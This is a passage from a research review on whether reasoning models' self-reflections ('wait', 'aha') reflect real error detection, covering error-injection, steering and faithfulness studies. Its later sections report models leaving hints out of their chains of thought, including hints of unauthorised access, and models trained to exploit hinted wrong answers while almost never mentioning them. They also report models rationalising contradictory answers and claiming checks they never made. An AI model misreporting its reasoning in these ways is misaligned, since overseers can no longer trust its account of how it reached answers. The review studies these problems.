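Many of the planted errors were also easy to check. In one problem, the overtime rate was 1.2 times normal pay, but the altered opening used 1.5. Llama 3.3 continued with 1.5 for a sentence, then wrote that the problem gives 1.2. Catching this error only requires rereading the question. Checking the numbers against the question would not catch the mistaken assumption that a 20% cut and a 20% rise cancel, because the model that makes it has copied every number correctly.

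### Seven kinds of damage

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata tested nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They chose 600 mathematics problems that every model could solve, cut each model's correct solution at one of five points, damaged the text there, and sampled eight continuations. They counted a model as having recovered if at least five of the eight were correct.

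The table lists the seven changes and how much longer or shorter the reasoning became, not counting the inserted text. The first two changes are meant to be harmless.

| Change to the text | Distilled R1, 14 billion | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| A correct step by another model | +1% | +8% |
| Paraphrase of everything so far | −62% | −44% |
| Random characters in the last step | +6% | +6% |
| A paragraph from Wikipedia | +54% | +167% |
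| A wrong step | +10% | +16% |
| An invented mathematical fact | +15% | +18% |
| The start of reasoning on an unrelated topic | +22% | +35% |

Most models recovered from almost every disruption to their reasoning. The smallest model did worst, and early disruptions did more harm than late ones. The strongest models stayed above 99% even after five successive wrong steps separated by some of their own reasoning. Recovering from a wrong step took little extra text, but recovering from an irrelevant paragraph took a lot.

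Surprisingly, the paraphrase lowered accuracy most consistently. In undamaged reasoning, about 15% of sentences express doubt. That share rose sharply after most kinds of damage and returned to normal within about five sentences. The paraphrase cut the share to 7% in the existing text, and the models then continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in 8% of their sentences. For seven of the nine models, the reasoning also became shorter.

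Von Recum and colleagues conclude that expressing doubt is a central part of recovery. If so, the wording of reflective training texts itself affects how readily a model questions its work. But the paraphrase changed all the text up to the cut, while the other changes affected only the last step, so the loss of doubt may not be the only cause. Adding "Wait" after a planted wrong step raised the recovery rate on logic problems by less than 1 point. Adding it after the start of an unrelated chain of thought raised the rate by 7 to 21 points, perhaps because there was more room to improve.

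A model can also express doubt without having detected an error. After a correct step written by another model, the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "Wait", checked the step and concluded that it was right. It may have been reacting to unfamiliar wording.

Recovering from an error seems to depend more on the model's ability to solve the problem than on the text it continues. QwQ-32B recovered 97% of the time when it took over damaged solutions written by the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The smaller model recovered only 67% of the time when it took over damaged solutions written by QwQ-32B.

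### What fine-tuning adds

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the ability to correct an error from the tendency to do so. He placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. If the model corrects the user's error but not an identical one of its "own", it has the knowledge and isn't using it. His measure of this gap, the blind spot, is

$$1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in its own reply})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}.$$

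Self-Correction Bench suggests that models can already notice errors before they are fine-tuned to do so. It measures a "blind spot" rate, which is how much less often a model corrects an error in its own output than the same error in a user's message. The rate averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3% on average, without any further training.

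Tsui then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 short texts written by reasoning models. On errors planted in GSM8K solutions, the model's blind spot fell from 97.1% to 34.7%. Before fine-tuning, it recovered from at most 2.9% of the errors in its own replies, since the probability in the denominator can't exceed 1. Afterwards it recovered from 36.3%. More than 98% of the training texts were not about mathematics, so they can hardly have taught it to check arithmetic. This is good evidence that fine-tuning mainly brought out an ability the model already had. Light fine-tuning failed in the experiments by Ye and colleagues, but their model had never seen a correction in pretraining, so it probably had less of this ability to begin with.

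Models usually learn to write "wait" from their training data. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, counted the word in the output of 120 models and checkpoints. OLMo-3 wrote it 0.04 times per thousand tokens after the main stage of pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training, a later stage whose data included reasoning texts. Of 14 models fine-tuned on reasoning texts from a base that lacked the word, 13 adopted it. In 17 of 18 reinforcement learning runs from such a base, the word stayed close to absent, although accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points across the runs. So a recent model's ability to reflect before fine-tuning may come from reflective texts in its pretraining data.

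Kou and colleagues also measured false alarms. They gave OLMo-3 pairs of partial solutions, identical except for one arithmetic error, and checked whether it wrote "wait" within two sentences. Their score is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where *H* is the share of texts with an error that "wait" follows, *F* is the share for texts without one, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that writes "wait" equally often in both cases scores 0.

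| OLMo-3, 7 billion parameters | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" after correct work | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 |

Before reinforcement learning, the model could already tell wrong steps from right ones to some extent. Training made it more likely to write "wait" at both kinds of step, but it also made the word a better sign of an error. So training improved error detection, at least in this one run.

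### A direction inside the model

A model that rarely writes reflections might still have an internal signal for them. In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for such a signal in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a pretrained model that reflected in only 0.6% of its solutions to MATH-500 problems. They compared it with an R1-distilled version, which reflected in almost all of its solutions.

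In the first experiment, the pretrained model continued the distilled model's reasoning from the point where the distilled model had written "wait". The pretrained model now reflected in 18.6% of cases. It may have recognised that something needed checking, or it may only have picked up the style of the inserted text. Inserting reasoning that stops where the distilled model did not reflect would help to separate these explanations.

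Zhu and colleagues next examined the models' hidden states, the long lists of numbers that each layer of a transformer produces at each token and passes to the next layer. They collected the states at the last token before a reflection, often a full stop. For comparison, they collected states at the same kinds of token where no reflection followed within 100 tokens. In both models, the two groups formed clearly separate clusters.

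The difference between the two averages gives a direction, which the researchers call the self-reflection vector:

$$v = \mu_{\text{reflect}} - \mu_{\text{other}}.$$

To strengthen or weaken reflection, they changed each hidden state *h* at a chosen layer to

$$\hat h = h + \alpha\, v\,\langle h, v\rangle,$$

where ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the inner product, which measures how far *h* already points along *v*. Suppose that a state has just two numbers, *h* = (2, 1), and that *v* = (0.5, 0). The inner product is 1, so with α = 0.2 the new state is (2.1, 1), and with α = −0.2 it is (1.9, 1). In general, the change multiplies the part of *h* along *v* by 1 + α‖*v*‖², so it amplifies or dampens a signal that is already there.

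The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

| Model | Unchanged | Reflection strengthened | Reflection weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 44.8 (1,294) | 56.8 (2,671) | – |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8 billion | 44.0 (1,613) | 57.7 (2,887) | – |
| Distilled R1, 1.5 billion | 84.1 (4,755) | 87.4 (9,458) | 83.2 (3,716) |
| Distilled R1, 7 billion | 92.7 (3,585) | 93.5 (8,959) | 91.2 (2,439) |

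Strengthening the signal helped most in the models without reasoning training. Extra length alone doesn't explain the improvement. When the researchers forced Qwen2.5-7B to continue by adding "wait", it wrote 3,986 tokens and scored only 46.0. Weakening the signal in the larger distilled model shortened its output by about a third and lowered its score by 1.5 points. The distilled models may therefore reflect more than they need to, which fits the finding by Kang and colleagues that most reflections only confirm an answer.

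It is less clear what the direction represents. A state just before "wait" has to differ from other states, because the model uses it to predict "wait". The clusters could therefore reflect the coming word rather than errors. Zhu and colleagues partly address this by showing that the direction has little in common with the model's representation of the word "wait", and that a direction found on science questions also works on mathematics. But they report only final scores, so the gains could come from more careful first answers rather than corrections.

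Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, derived a direction from errors instead of from words. They planted an arithmetic error at the start of the reasoning. On GSM8K, distilled R1 models carried the error through to a wrong conclusion but still gave the right final answer in 55–78% of cases. They compared the hidden states during these final answers with those during correct answers that followed correct reasoning. Strengthening the difference made the models better at identifying mistakes, and weakening it made them worse. This direction is closer to a signal for errors, though the errors were still planted.

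### Planted errors and a model's own

A planted error is often a step the model would rarely have written, and that low probability alone may be enough for the model to detect it. A model's own error is by definition a step to which it gave a high probability. If a model rates it likely that the two price changes cancel, it will probably still do so when it rereads the sentence.

Models do much worse on their own errors than on planted ones. In the study by Phan and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter distilled model, working without planted errors, reached a wrong conclusion in its reasoning on 17.5% of GSM8K problems. It still gave the right final answer on 1.9% of all problems, so it recovered from about 11% of its own failures. The other three models recovered from 5–9% of theirs. Tsui found that models caught only 4.3–10.8% of their own uncorrected errors, even when he presented the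 errors as somebody else's. Essential AI gave checkpoints their own wrong solutions to GSM8K problems, followed by "Wait,". Checkpoints with more pretraining acknowledged errors more often (a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of compute), but their accuracy was barely better (a correlation of 0.26).

Part of this gap comes from how hard the problems are. A model makes its own errors mostly on problems that it finds hard, and Essential AI kept only questions that every checkpoint of the same size had got wrong. Errors can be planted in problems that the model solves easily, and the study by von Recum and colleagues used only such problems.

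In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) compared planted and natural errors on the same tasks. They fine-tuned models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the solutions contained planted errors, each followed by an announcement of the mistake and the correct step, with the errors masked. They then tested whether the models noticed new planted errors and natural errors made by a copy trained only on clean solutions.

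| Model and task | Planted errors noticed | Natural errors noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

For multiplication, the planted errors differed from natural ones mainly in where they occurred. The program that planted them could reproduce at least 95% of the natural errors exactly, but it put errors at random places, where the model might well have calculated the right result. Natural errors occur where the model's own calculation fails. Fine-tuning did teach these models to notice errors, but mostly in places where they needed the least help.

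Noticing an error is also easier than correcting it. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on different proportions of self-correction texts with the mistakes masked. With a higher proportion of these texts, the model tried again more often, but the share of retries that improved the response stayed the same. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) attributes such results to the training loss, which rewards the model for matching a whole text without separating the decision to revise from the quality of the revision. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, a model that announced a mistake but failed to correct it almost always repeated the same wrong step.

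## Why might a reflection not describe what the model computed?

Training doesn't check whether a reflection matches the computation that produced it. Supervised fine-tuning trains a student model to match its training texts, and reinforcement learning rewards it for correct answers. The model can do well at both while writing "wait" for reasons unrelated to doubt. Training texts assembled from wrong and correct solutions also describe doubt that nobody had.

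### Two meanings of "faithful"

A reflection is causally faithful if it influences the answer, so that deleting or changing it would change what the model writes next. It is descriptively faithful if its words match the model's internal state. For example, "wait" would be descriptively faithful if the model's hidden states encoded a probable error before the model wrote the word.

Suppose again that the student's computation favours 100 in the price problem from the start, but the student writes 96 first because its training texts do. This is possible because hidden states can contain information about the answer before the model writes any reasoning, as *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) points out. The student may switch to 100 only after writing "wait", which comes just before the correct path in those texts. Deleting the reflection would then leave the answer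 at 96, so the reflection affects the answer even though it describes a discovery the student didn't make.

A reflection can also be accurate without influencing the solution. The student's hidden states might represent the error as soon as it writes "the changes cancel", which would make "wait" a true report. But the student might calculate 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 and reach 100 even if somebody deleted the reflection.

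A report can also be accurate by luck. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, therefore count a model's report about itself as introspective only if it is accurate and the state it describes helped cause it. When they asked Gemini 1.5 Pro for a poem about elephants and an account of its creative process, the account included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model can't do. It was most likely imitating what people write about their own work.

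Their other example is temperature, the setting for randomness. Gemini 1.0 Pro correctly judged that its temperature was low, citing the consistency of its responses. The temperature affects the text and the text affects the report, so the report can meet both conditions. However, one right answer to a question with two options is weak evidence, and the same prompt at a high temperature didn't produce an accurate report. By the same standard, "Wait, that's not right" could be a true report even if the model finds the error by rereading its own text, but not if it writes the sentence only because such sentences usually come at that point.

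### How a text can work without describing anything

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare a language model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who can add one word every ten seconds and then loses all memory of the work. Anything the person needs later has to be on the board. But the board doesn't record the thinking between one word and the next, and the person may write in a private code. In the same way, only the text carries information from one token to the next. (Programs do store hidden states to save time, but the model could recompute them from the text.)

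Levy and colleagues illustrate the private code with the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number depends on all the earlier ones. A program could write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 instead and subtract 10 from each number before using it. Every written number would affect the result, but a reader who took them at face value would get the sequence wrong. Levy and colleagues suggest that "I need to reconsider this approach" might likewise stand for something other than reconsidering.

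This proves that such a code is possible, but it doesn't show that language models use one. Levy and colleagues also point out that pretraining on ordinary language may incline a model to use words with their usual meanings instead, since a private code would go against its training or take extra computation.

A simpler possibility is that "wait" is just a habit. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) found that the intermediate values in a chain of thought affect the final output, while removing the words around them does not reduce accuracy. In the price problem, 0.96P is such a value, but "Wait, this doesn't seem right" contains none. If that phrase affects the output, it must do so in some other way, such as by signalling a change of path.

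### Whose mistake, and whose doubt?

An assembled reflective text may use a single "I" for the work of different models. In LEMMA, for example, LLaMA3-8B can supply the wrong step and GPT-4o the correction. When a reasoning model writes a reflective text by itself, the same model at least makes the mistake and corrects it.

Pan and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to correct the errors in a previous attempt, so it was told that something was wrong before it read the first step. It wrote "wait" because the prompt instructed it to use a phrase of that kind, not because a solver who believed that the two changes cancel began to doubt it.

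Some of the stock phrases give a reason for the doubt, which may not fit the actual error. One is "The result looks strange", but LEMMA cuts each wrong path at its first wrong step, often before there is a result. Another is a proposal to verify "this calculation", but nearly half of LLaMA3-8B's errors on MATH were misreadings of the question. GPT-4o presumably avoids the worst mismatches because the prompt asks for a natural transition, but the filter on final answers would not remove any that occur.

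Hindsight can also affect the explanation that follows. A teacher with the reference solution may see that a step is wrong and then give a reason that a student working alone could not have found. In the price problem, anyone who rereads the question can find the reason. On a harder problem, the teacher might write "this step loses a solution" because the reference has two solutions and the attempt has one. A student that can't detect the lost solution can learn only to write such sentences, so when it writes one about a new problem, it reports a check it never made.

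SkillFactory avoids part of this problem because the same model writes the attempts and the reflections. But a program uses the known answer to discard reflections with the wrong verdict, so the remaining reflections can include lucky guesses.

### Can imitation become grounded?

Where the words came from may not matter if the student learns to connect them with real errors. A phrase is grounded if the student writes it because the student itself has detected an error. The argument that phrases can become grounded is based on the training loss.

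Suppose that 30% of the steps in the data are wrong, and that "wait" follows every wrong step and no correct one. A student that can't tell them apart does best to give "wait" a probability of 0.3 after every step. Its average loss at these points is then

$$-0.3 \ln 0.3 - 0.7 \ln 0.7 \approx 0.61.$$

A student that can always tell has a loss of 0. Training therefore pushes the student to represent whether the last step was wrong, and it makes no difference that the word came from another model with an answer key. In general, the most that the student can gain from detecting errors is

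$$I(E;W) = H(W) - H(W \mid E),$$

where *E* is whether the step is wrong and *W* is whether the phrase follows. *H*(*W*) is the lowest average loss without knowing *E*, and *H*(*W* | *E*) is the lowest average loss when *E* is known.

The student may already have some internal sign of its errors before it is trained on reflections. Ye and colleagues used a simple classifier to predict whether a quantity was ready to calculate from the hidden states of a model trained only on correct solutions. The classifier was almost always right, but it detected about 60% of the cases where the model had in fact just named a quantity too early. In those cases, "wait" can report an error that is detectable in the hidden states. In the other 40%, as far as this classifier can show, the hidden states contain the same error as the text. A teacher with the answer key can still insert a doubt there, but the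 student has no sign of the error to connect it to.

An earlier paper by Ye and colleagues traces many of these mistakes to hidden states that wrongly mark a quantity as ready or necessary. Some of the mistakes can be detected before the model writes its first step.

The argument for grounding fails when a fixed expression of doubt follows correct and wrong steps equally often, because *H*(*W* | *E*) then equals *H*(*W*) and detecting errors doesn't help the student predict the expression. ASTRO's "But wait" question comes close to this, although the verdict that follows it depends on whether the work is right.

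Even when a verdict is informative, the student may have produced it without detecting the error. In the training set Kim and colleagues built for ASTRO, about two-thirds of the texts reach a wrong answer first, and only about an eighth of those reach a second wrong answer. A student could ignore the mathematics, doubt every first answer and approve every second one. It would match the first verdict in about two-thirds of the texts and the second in nearly 90% of the texts that have one. In LEMMA, every text contains a mistake, so the student can expect a retraction without finding the mistake.

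Other ways of building the data leave less room for such shortcuts. *LogicTrack* (2026) puts a backtracking marker only after steps that failed a logic check, and mixes texts that have one correction with texts that have several or none. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) puts a tick or a cross after every step. Predicting the marker should then depend less on a step's position in the text and more on its content. A bare marker also claims less than a stated reason. It can be right even if the student has no idea what is wrong with the step, whereas a stated reason can be false even when the step is wrong. ViCo's filter tests stated reasons against the program that follows them, not against whatever led the model to write them.

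### The case against reading the words as thoughts

In *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues make the best-known objection to taking reflections at face value. Their main example is the "aha moment" that DeepSeek's researchers reported in R1's chain of thought. A person who says "aha" is reporting a sudden change of internal state. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, a language model undergoes no such change, and its computation after "aha" differs from its computation before only because the input contains one more token.

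They propose to treat the chain of thought as an addition to the prompt. For a problem *T*, the model learns to write some extra text *A* such that

$$P(\text{solve } T \mid T + A) > P(\text{solve } T \mid T),$$

and *A* doesn't have to make sense to a reader. This view allows a reflection to influence the answer but denies that its words need to describe anything. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that some passages may be accurate. They think the accuracy may be a by-product of imitating human writing, so users shouldn't rely on it. They also cite an experiment in which people who saw the reasoning trusted the answer more, whether or not it was correct.

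*Beyond Semantics* (2025) trained transformers to solve mazes, using texts that contained the steps of a standard search algorithm followed by the path it found. When the researchers swapped the steps between mazes, so that each path followed the steps for a different maze, accuracy stayed as high or rose. It fell only when they mixed matching and swapped steps. In another experiment, on question answering, models fine-tuned on wrong reasoning with correct answers did better than models fine-tuned on correct reasoning.

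These results show that a text can help a model even if it makes no sense, but not that a model ignores the meaning of a text that does make sense. Unlike a student trained on swapped steps, a student trained on matching steps can use them to find the path. The results are also only indirect evidence about reflections, because the search steps contain no expressions of doubt.

The argument about "aha" seems weaker. Anything the word describes has to happen before it, while the model processes the preceding text, so comparing the computation just before "aha" with the computation just after it is the wrong test. Ye and colleagues used a classifier to show that hidden states can differ depending on whether the last step was a mistake, and such a difference could make "wait" more probable. These states are internal even though the model recomputes them from the text.

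Published replies to the sceptics tend to be about capability or scale. In a blog post about a similar paper, Goedecke objects that the paper's toy models never choose between options, which he considers essential to reasoning. His objection applies less to maze search, which consists of choices, but results from mazes still may not carry over to large reasoning models.

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) quotes Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI as saying that the company's model reasons "like a human would". He cites the chain of thought behind the model's solution of the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. OpenAI released a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model, so readers can't check from it whether the original words matched the computation. Kambhampati doesn't dispute the solution, which shows that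 the model can solve the problem but not whether its chain of thought describes how it did so. In the same essay, Pavel Izmailov of New York University and Anthropic doubts that reinforcement learning encourages models to write faithful chains of thought.

### Observations that would tell the views apart

Benchmark scores can't settle the dispute, because reflective text could raise accuracy under either view. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) notes that a model's later computation may ignore what it has written, and that changing the text can test this. If the student goes back to answering 96 when a researcher deletes the reflection, the reflection influenced the answer. But a meaningless cue would influence it too. The two views predict different results for the comparisons below.

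| Test | If the words report detected errors | If the words are only a learned cue |
|---|---|---|
| Show the same solution with a correct and a wrong last step | "Wait" follows the wrong step more often | "Wait" follows both equally often |
| Replace the stated reason with a false one | The next steps tend to follow the false reason | The student still switches to the correct path |
| Weaken an internal signal of errors | The student writes "wait" less often after mistakes | The student writes "wait" as often as before |
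| Move the doubts in the training texts to random steps | The student corrects fewer of its own errors | The student does about as well |

The first test should use the model's own mistakes, since a planted mistake may stand out merely because it is improbable. In the second, the problems have to be hard for the student, because a capable student may ignore a false reason simply because it can solve the problem. In the third, researchers have to identify the signal from errors rather than from the word "wait", or they may suppress only the word.

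Testing the effect of hindsight requires a different comparison, between two students trained on the same number of doubts. The first could train on doubts placed wherever the answer key shows a mistake, and the second on doubts placed only after mistakes already detectable in its own hidden states. If hindsight teaches a student to invent reasons, the first student should cite nonexistent errors more often.

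## What do experiments show about whether reflections are faithful?

Reflections carry some information about errors and uncertainty, but less than their wording suggests, and many have little effect on the answer. The best-known experiments on faithfulness test whole chains of thought, so they show only how far readers can trust a model's account of its reasoning in general. Newer experiments test the reflections themselves.

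### Hints that the chain of thought leaves out

In April 2025, Anthropic published a test of whether models mention what influenced their answers. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions. They attributed an answer to a Stanford professor, put it in fake metadata around the question, or told the model it had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

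On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. For "unauthorised access" hints, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains of thought that left out the hint were substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

When the researchers trained a Claude model further with reinforcement learning on hard mathematics and programming problems, it began to mention hints more often. The rate rose by a relative 63% on MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects, and 41% on GPQA, a set of harder science questions, then levelled off at 28% and 20% respectively.

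In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to choose these answers over 99% of the time, but in most test scenarios they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. In one example, Claude argued for the right answer and then abruptly switched to the hinted one. A student model trained on reflective texts might likewise give a mathematical reason for a switch that it only learned to imitate, but the hint tests don't measure how often this happens.

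In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open models, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 answers. When a hint influenced an answer, the model acknowledged it between 39.7% of the time (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% of the time (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). The developer and the training method predicted this rate better than the model's size did. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers.

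These percentages depend on the method used to classify the answers. When Young classified the same 10,276 influenced answers by three methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The tests clearly show that models leave out causes of their answers, but the exact rates and small differences between models mean little.

Researchers also dispute whether leaving out a hint makes a chain of thought unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that it can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that checking for a mention can mislead. Suppose a user hints that the original price was 100, and the model works out 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 and divides. The hint may have prompted the calculation, but the calculation may still have produced the answer. Anthropic also points out that its questions were easy enough to answer without a chain of thought.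 On harder problems, a model may be unable to avoid writing down the reasoning it uses.

Hint tests check descriptive faithfulness, meaning whether the words match what happened inside the model, and they detect only omissions. They don't show whether the model writes "wait" after detecting an error, or whether removing the word would change the answer.

### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

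A model can also give a misleading account when the prompt contains no hint. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?". One answer in each pair must be yes and the other no, but the models sometimes gave the same answer to both and gave a plausible argument for each.

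For example, when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash said no, explaining that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it also said no, explaining that comparing places on different continents makes no sense. It answered no to the first question in 99% of attempts and to the second in 63%.

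The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 points and the errors matched a general bias towards yes or no on questions of that type.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 0.04% |

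The last figure is compatible with Anthropic's 25% for the same model, though the two are far apart. Anthropic counted only answers that a hint had changed, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted all pairs, including the great majority where nothing would lead the model to contradict itself.

The wording of a question might also change which facts a model recalls, which would make the model mistaken but not unfaithful, but this can't explain all the cases. In 18% of the typical model's unfaithful pairs, the model used the same facts for both questions and changed only the argument. The researchers also found that a model's hidden states partly encoded the bias before the reasoning began. However, ambiguous questions had inflated the measured rates of unfaithfulness, which ranged from 3.2% to 19.6% before the researchers improved their filter.

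Arcuschin and colleagues also examined correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition, and found something closer to an unfaithful reflection. One problem was to find the exponents for which an equation has solutions in whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning turned off, tried a single set of numbers for the exponent 2. It then wrote that, after "careful examination of the constraints", there were no solutions for any exponent of 2 or more, although the text contains no such examination.

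When the researchers asked the strongest models about such steps separately, the models classified them as illogical, so they could apparently recognise the fault. Reasoning models took these shortcuts less often than ordinary models from the same developer. This evidence also bears on the descriptive meaning, since it compares the claims in the text with what the model did. But part of the comparison is with other text, and a model could in principle have examined the constraints internally, although that is unlikely for a proof covering infinitely many cases.

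### Changing one step at a time

To find out whether a passage influences a model's answer, researchers change the passage and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) did this with the chains of thought of a 175-billion-parameter model. *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to individual steps, including those in which a model checks its own work.

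For each step *s*, they make an altered version *s′* by slightly changing its numbers. They then make the model answer immediately after the step, and record the probability of *y*\*, the answer it gives after its full chain of thought. They do this once with the original earlier steps *C* and once with *C′*, in which those steps also have altered numbers. This gives two effects:

$$N = P(y^* \mid C, s) - P(y^* \mid C, s'), \qquad S = P(y^* \mid C', s) - P(y^* \mid C', s').$$

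*N* measures how much the answer needs the step when everything before it is intact. *S* measures how well the step can support the answer when the earlier work is unreliable. The True-Thinking Score is

$$\text{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|N| + |S|\big).$$

A solution to the price problem might end with the check "100 falls to 80, then rises to 96". With the earlier steps intact, the probability of 100 might be 0.98 after the original check and 0.97 after an altered one. With the earlier steps altered, those probabilities might be 0.40 and 0.10. The score is the average of the two differences, (0.01 + 0.30)/2 = 0.155. The check hardly mattered in the original solution, but the model could use it to recover from mistakes. Zhao and colleagues would call the check decorative if changing it made almost no difference in either case.

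They counted steps with scores of at most 0.005 as decorative. On MATH, such steps made up nearly 60% of the chain of thought for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks. On AIME problems, the steps of a distilled 7-billion-parameter R1 model averaged about 0.03, and only 6.4% scored above 0.3.

In some cases, the model wrote a correct check after incorrect steps but still answered incorrectly. Zhao and colleagues then changed the model's hidden states during the check by adding the average difference between high-scoring and low-scoring steps. At best, this corrected the answer in about 51% of these cases. The check therefore contained information that the model could use but normally didn't. This is strong evidence that some reflections are not causally faithful, even when their content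 is correct.

A low score is weaker evidence against expressions of doubt. "Wait, this doesn't seem right" contains no numbers, so this kind of change can't alter it. The model also has to answer immediately after the step, so the test can't detect a reflection that works by starting a different line of reasoning. If "wait" makes the model stop and recalculate over the next three sentences, the test ends before the recalculation begins. A check that confirms a correct answer should also score low, since it has nothing to change.

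*Nudgeability* (2026) tests how reasoning models respond to inserted text that resembles a reflection. It reports that the models follow the signals of confidence in this text without tracking their own competence. This shows that such wording can influence a model, but not whether the reflections a model writes itself are accurate.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a model needs to be trained on the decorative steps. They took 300 solutions written by a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model, deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps, and trained the same model on the rest. Its score on MATH stayed at 88, while its reasoning shrank from 732 to 488 tokens, a reduction of a third rather than the 66% they report. On GSM8K, its score rose from 76 to 87. Text with little influence on the answer can therefore be left out of the training data, at least for a model that can already reason.

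### Do expressions of doubt follow wrong steps?

In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) examined whether what a reflection expresses matches the quality of the work it refers to. They divided 1,260 chains of thought from five models into about 248,000 steps. Language models then labelled each step, linked it to the earlier steps it used or commented on, and judged whether its reasoning was correct.

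For the three reasoning models, QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss-120B, the mathematics and science results were as follows.

| Reflection on the step | Steps that were correct |
|---|---|
| Positive, such as "Looks good" | 78.1% |
| Uncertain, such as "I am not sure" | 66.2% |
| Negative | 45.6% |

A step was thus about two and a half times as likely to be wrong when the model criticised it as when the model approved it. This is evidence that the reflections are faithful in the descriptive sense, because they carry information about errors. But they are far from reliable, since nearly half of the criticised steps were correct and more than a fifth of the approved ones were wrong.

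The figures also don't show that errors cause the doubts. A model could doubt its work more on hard problems without detecting which steps are wrong. Suppose that there are equally many steps on easy and hard problems, and that 80% of the easy problems' steps and 50% of the hard problems' steps are correct. If the model doubts a random 5% of the steps on easy problems and 25% on hard ones, 55% of the doubted steps will be correct, compared with 67% of the others. The doubts would seem to indicate errors even though the model hadn't detected any. Kou and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing texts that were identical except for one error, and they still found a difference for OLMo-3.

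Lee and colleagues also counted corrections that models make in the middle of a solution, which Kang and colleagues' study of first answers couldn't detect. The models checked an intermediate step about 19 times per chain of thought and a final answer about six times. Where a check led to an explicit correction, 64% of the original steps and 84% of their replacements were correct. The corrections therefore improved the text overall, but at most 36% of them repaired a wrong step, since the other original steps were already correct.

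In the reasoning models' texts, 79.6% of the wrong steps had no link to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning. Another 6% did lead to the final answer, but the answer was correct anyway, so the model must have made up for the error without the text showing how. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) classifies a recovery like this as unfaithful unless the model explicitly identifies the error.

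The links come from reading the text, so Lee and colleagues compared them with a causal measure. For QwQ-32B's solutions to AIME problems, they hid one step at a time from the model and measured how much its probabilities for each later step changed. These changes predicted the links barely better than assuming that each step depends on the steps closest to it. The measure may be crude, because distance alone adds noise to it. But the result is a reason not to infer from "let's go back to where we called the price P" that the model's computation returned to that step.

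### Noticing a conflict without acting on it

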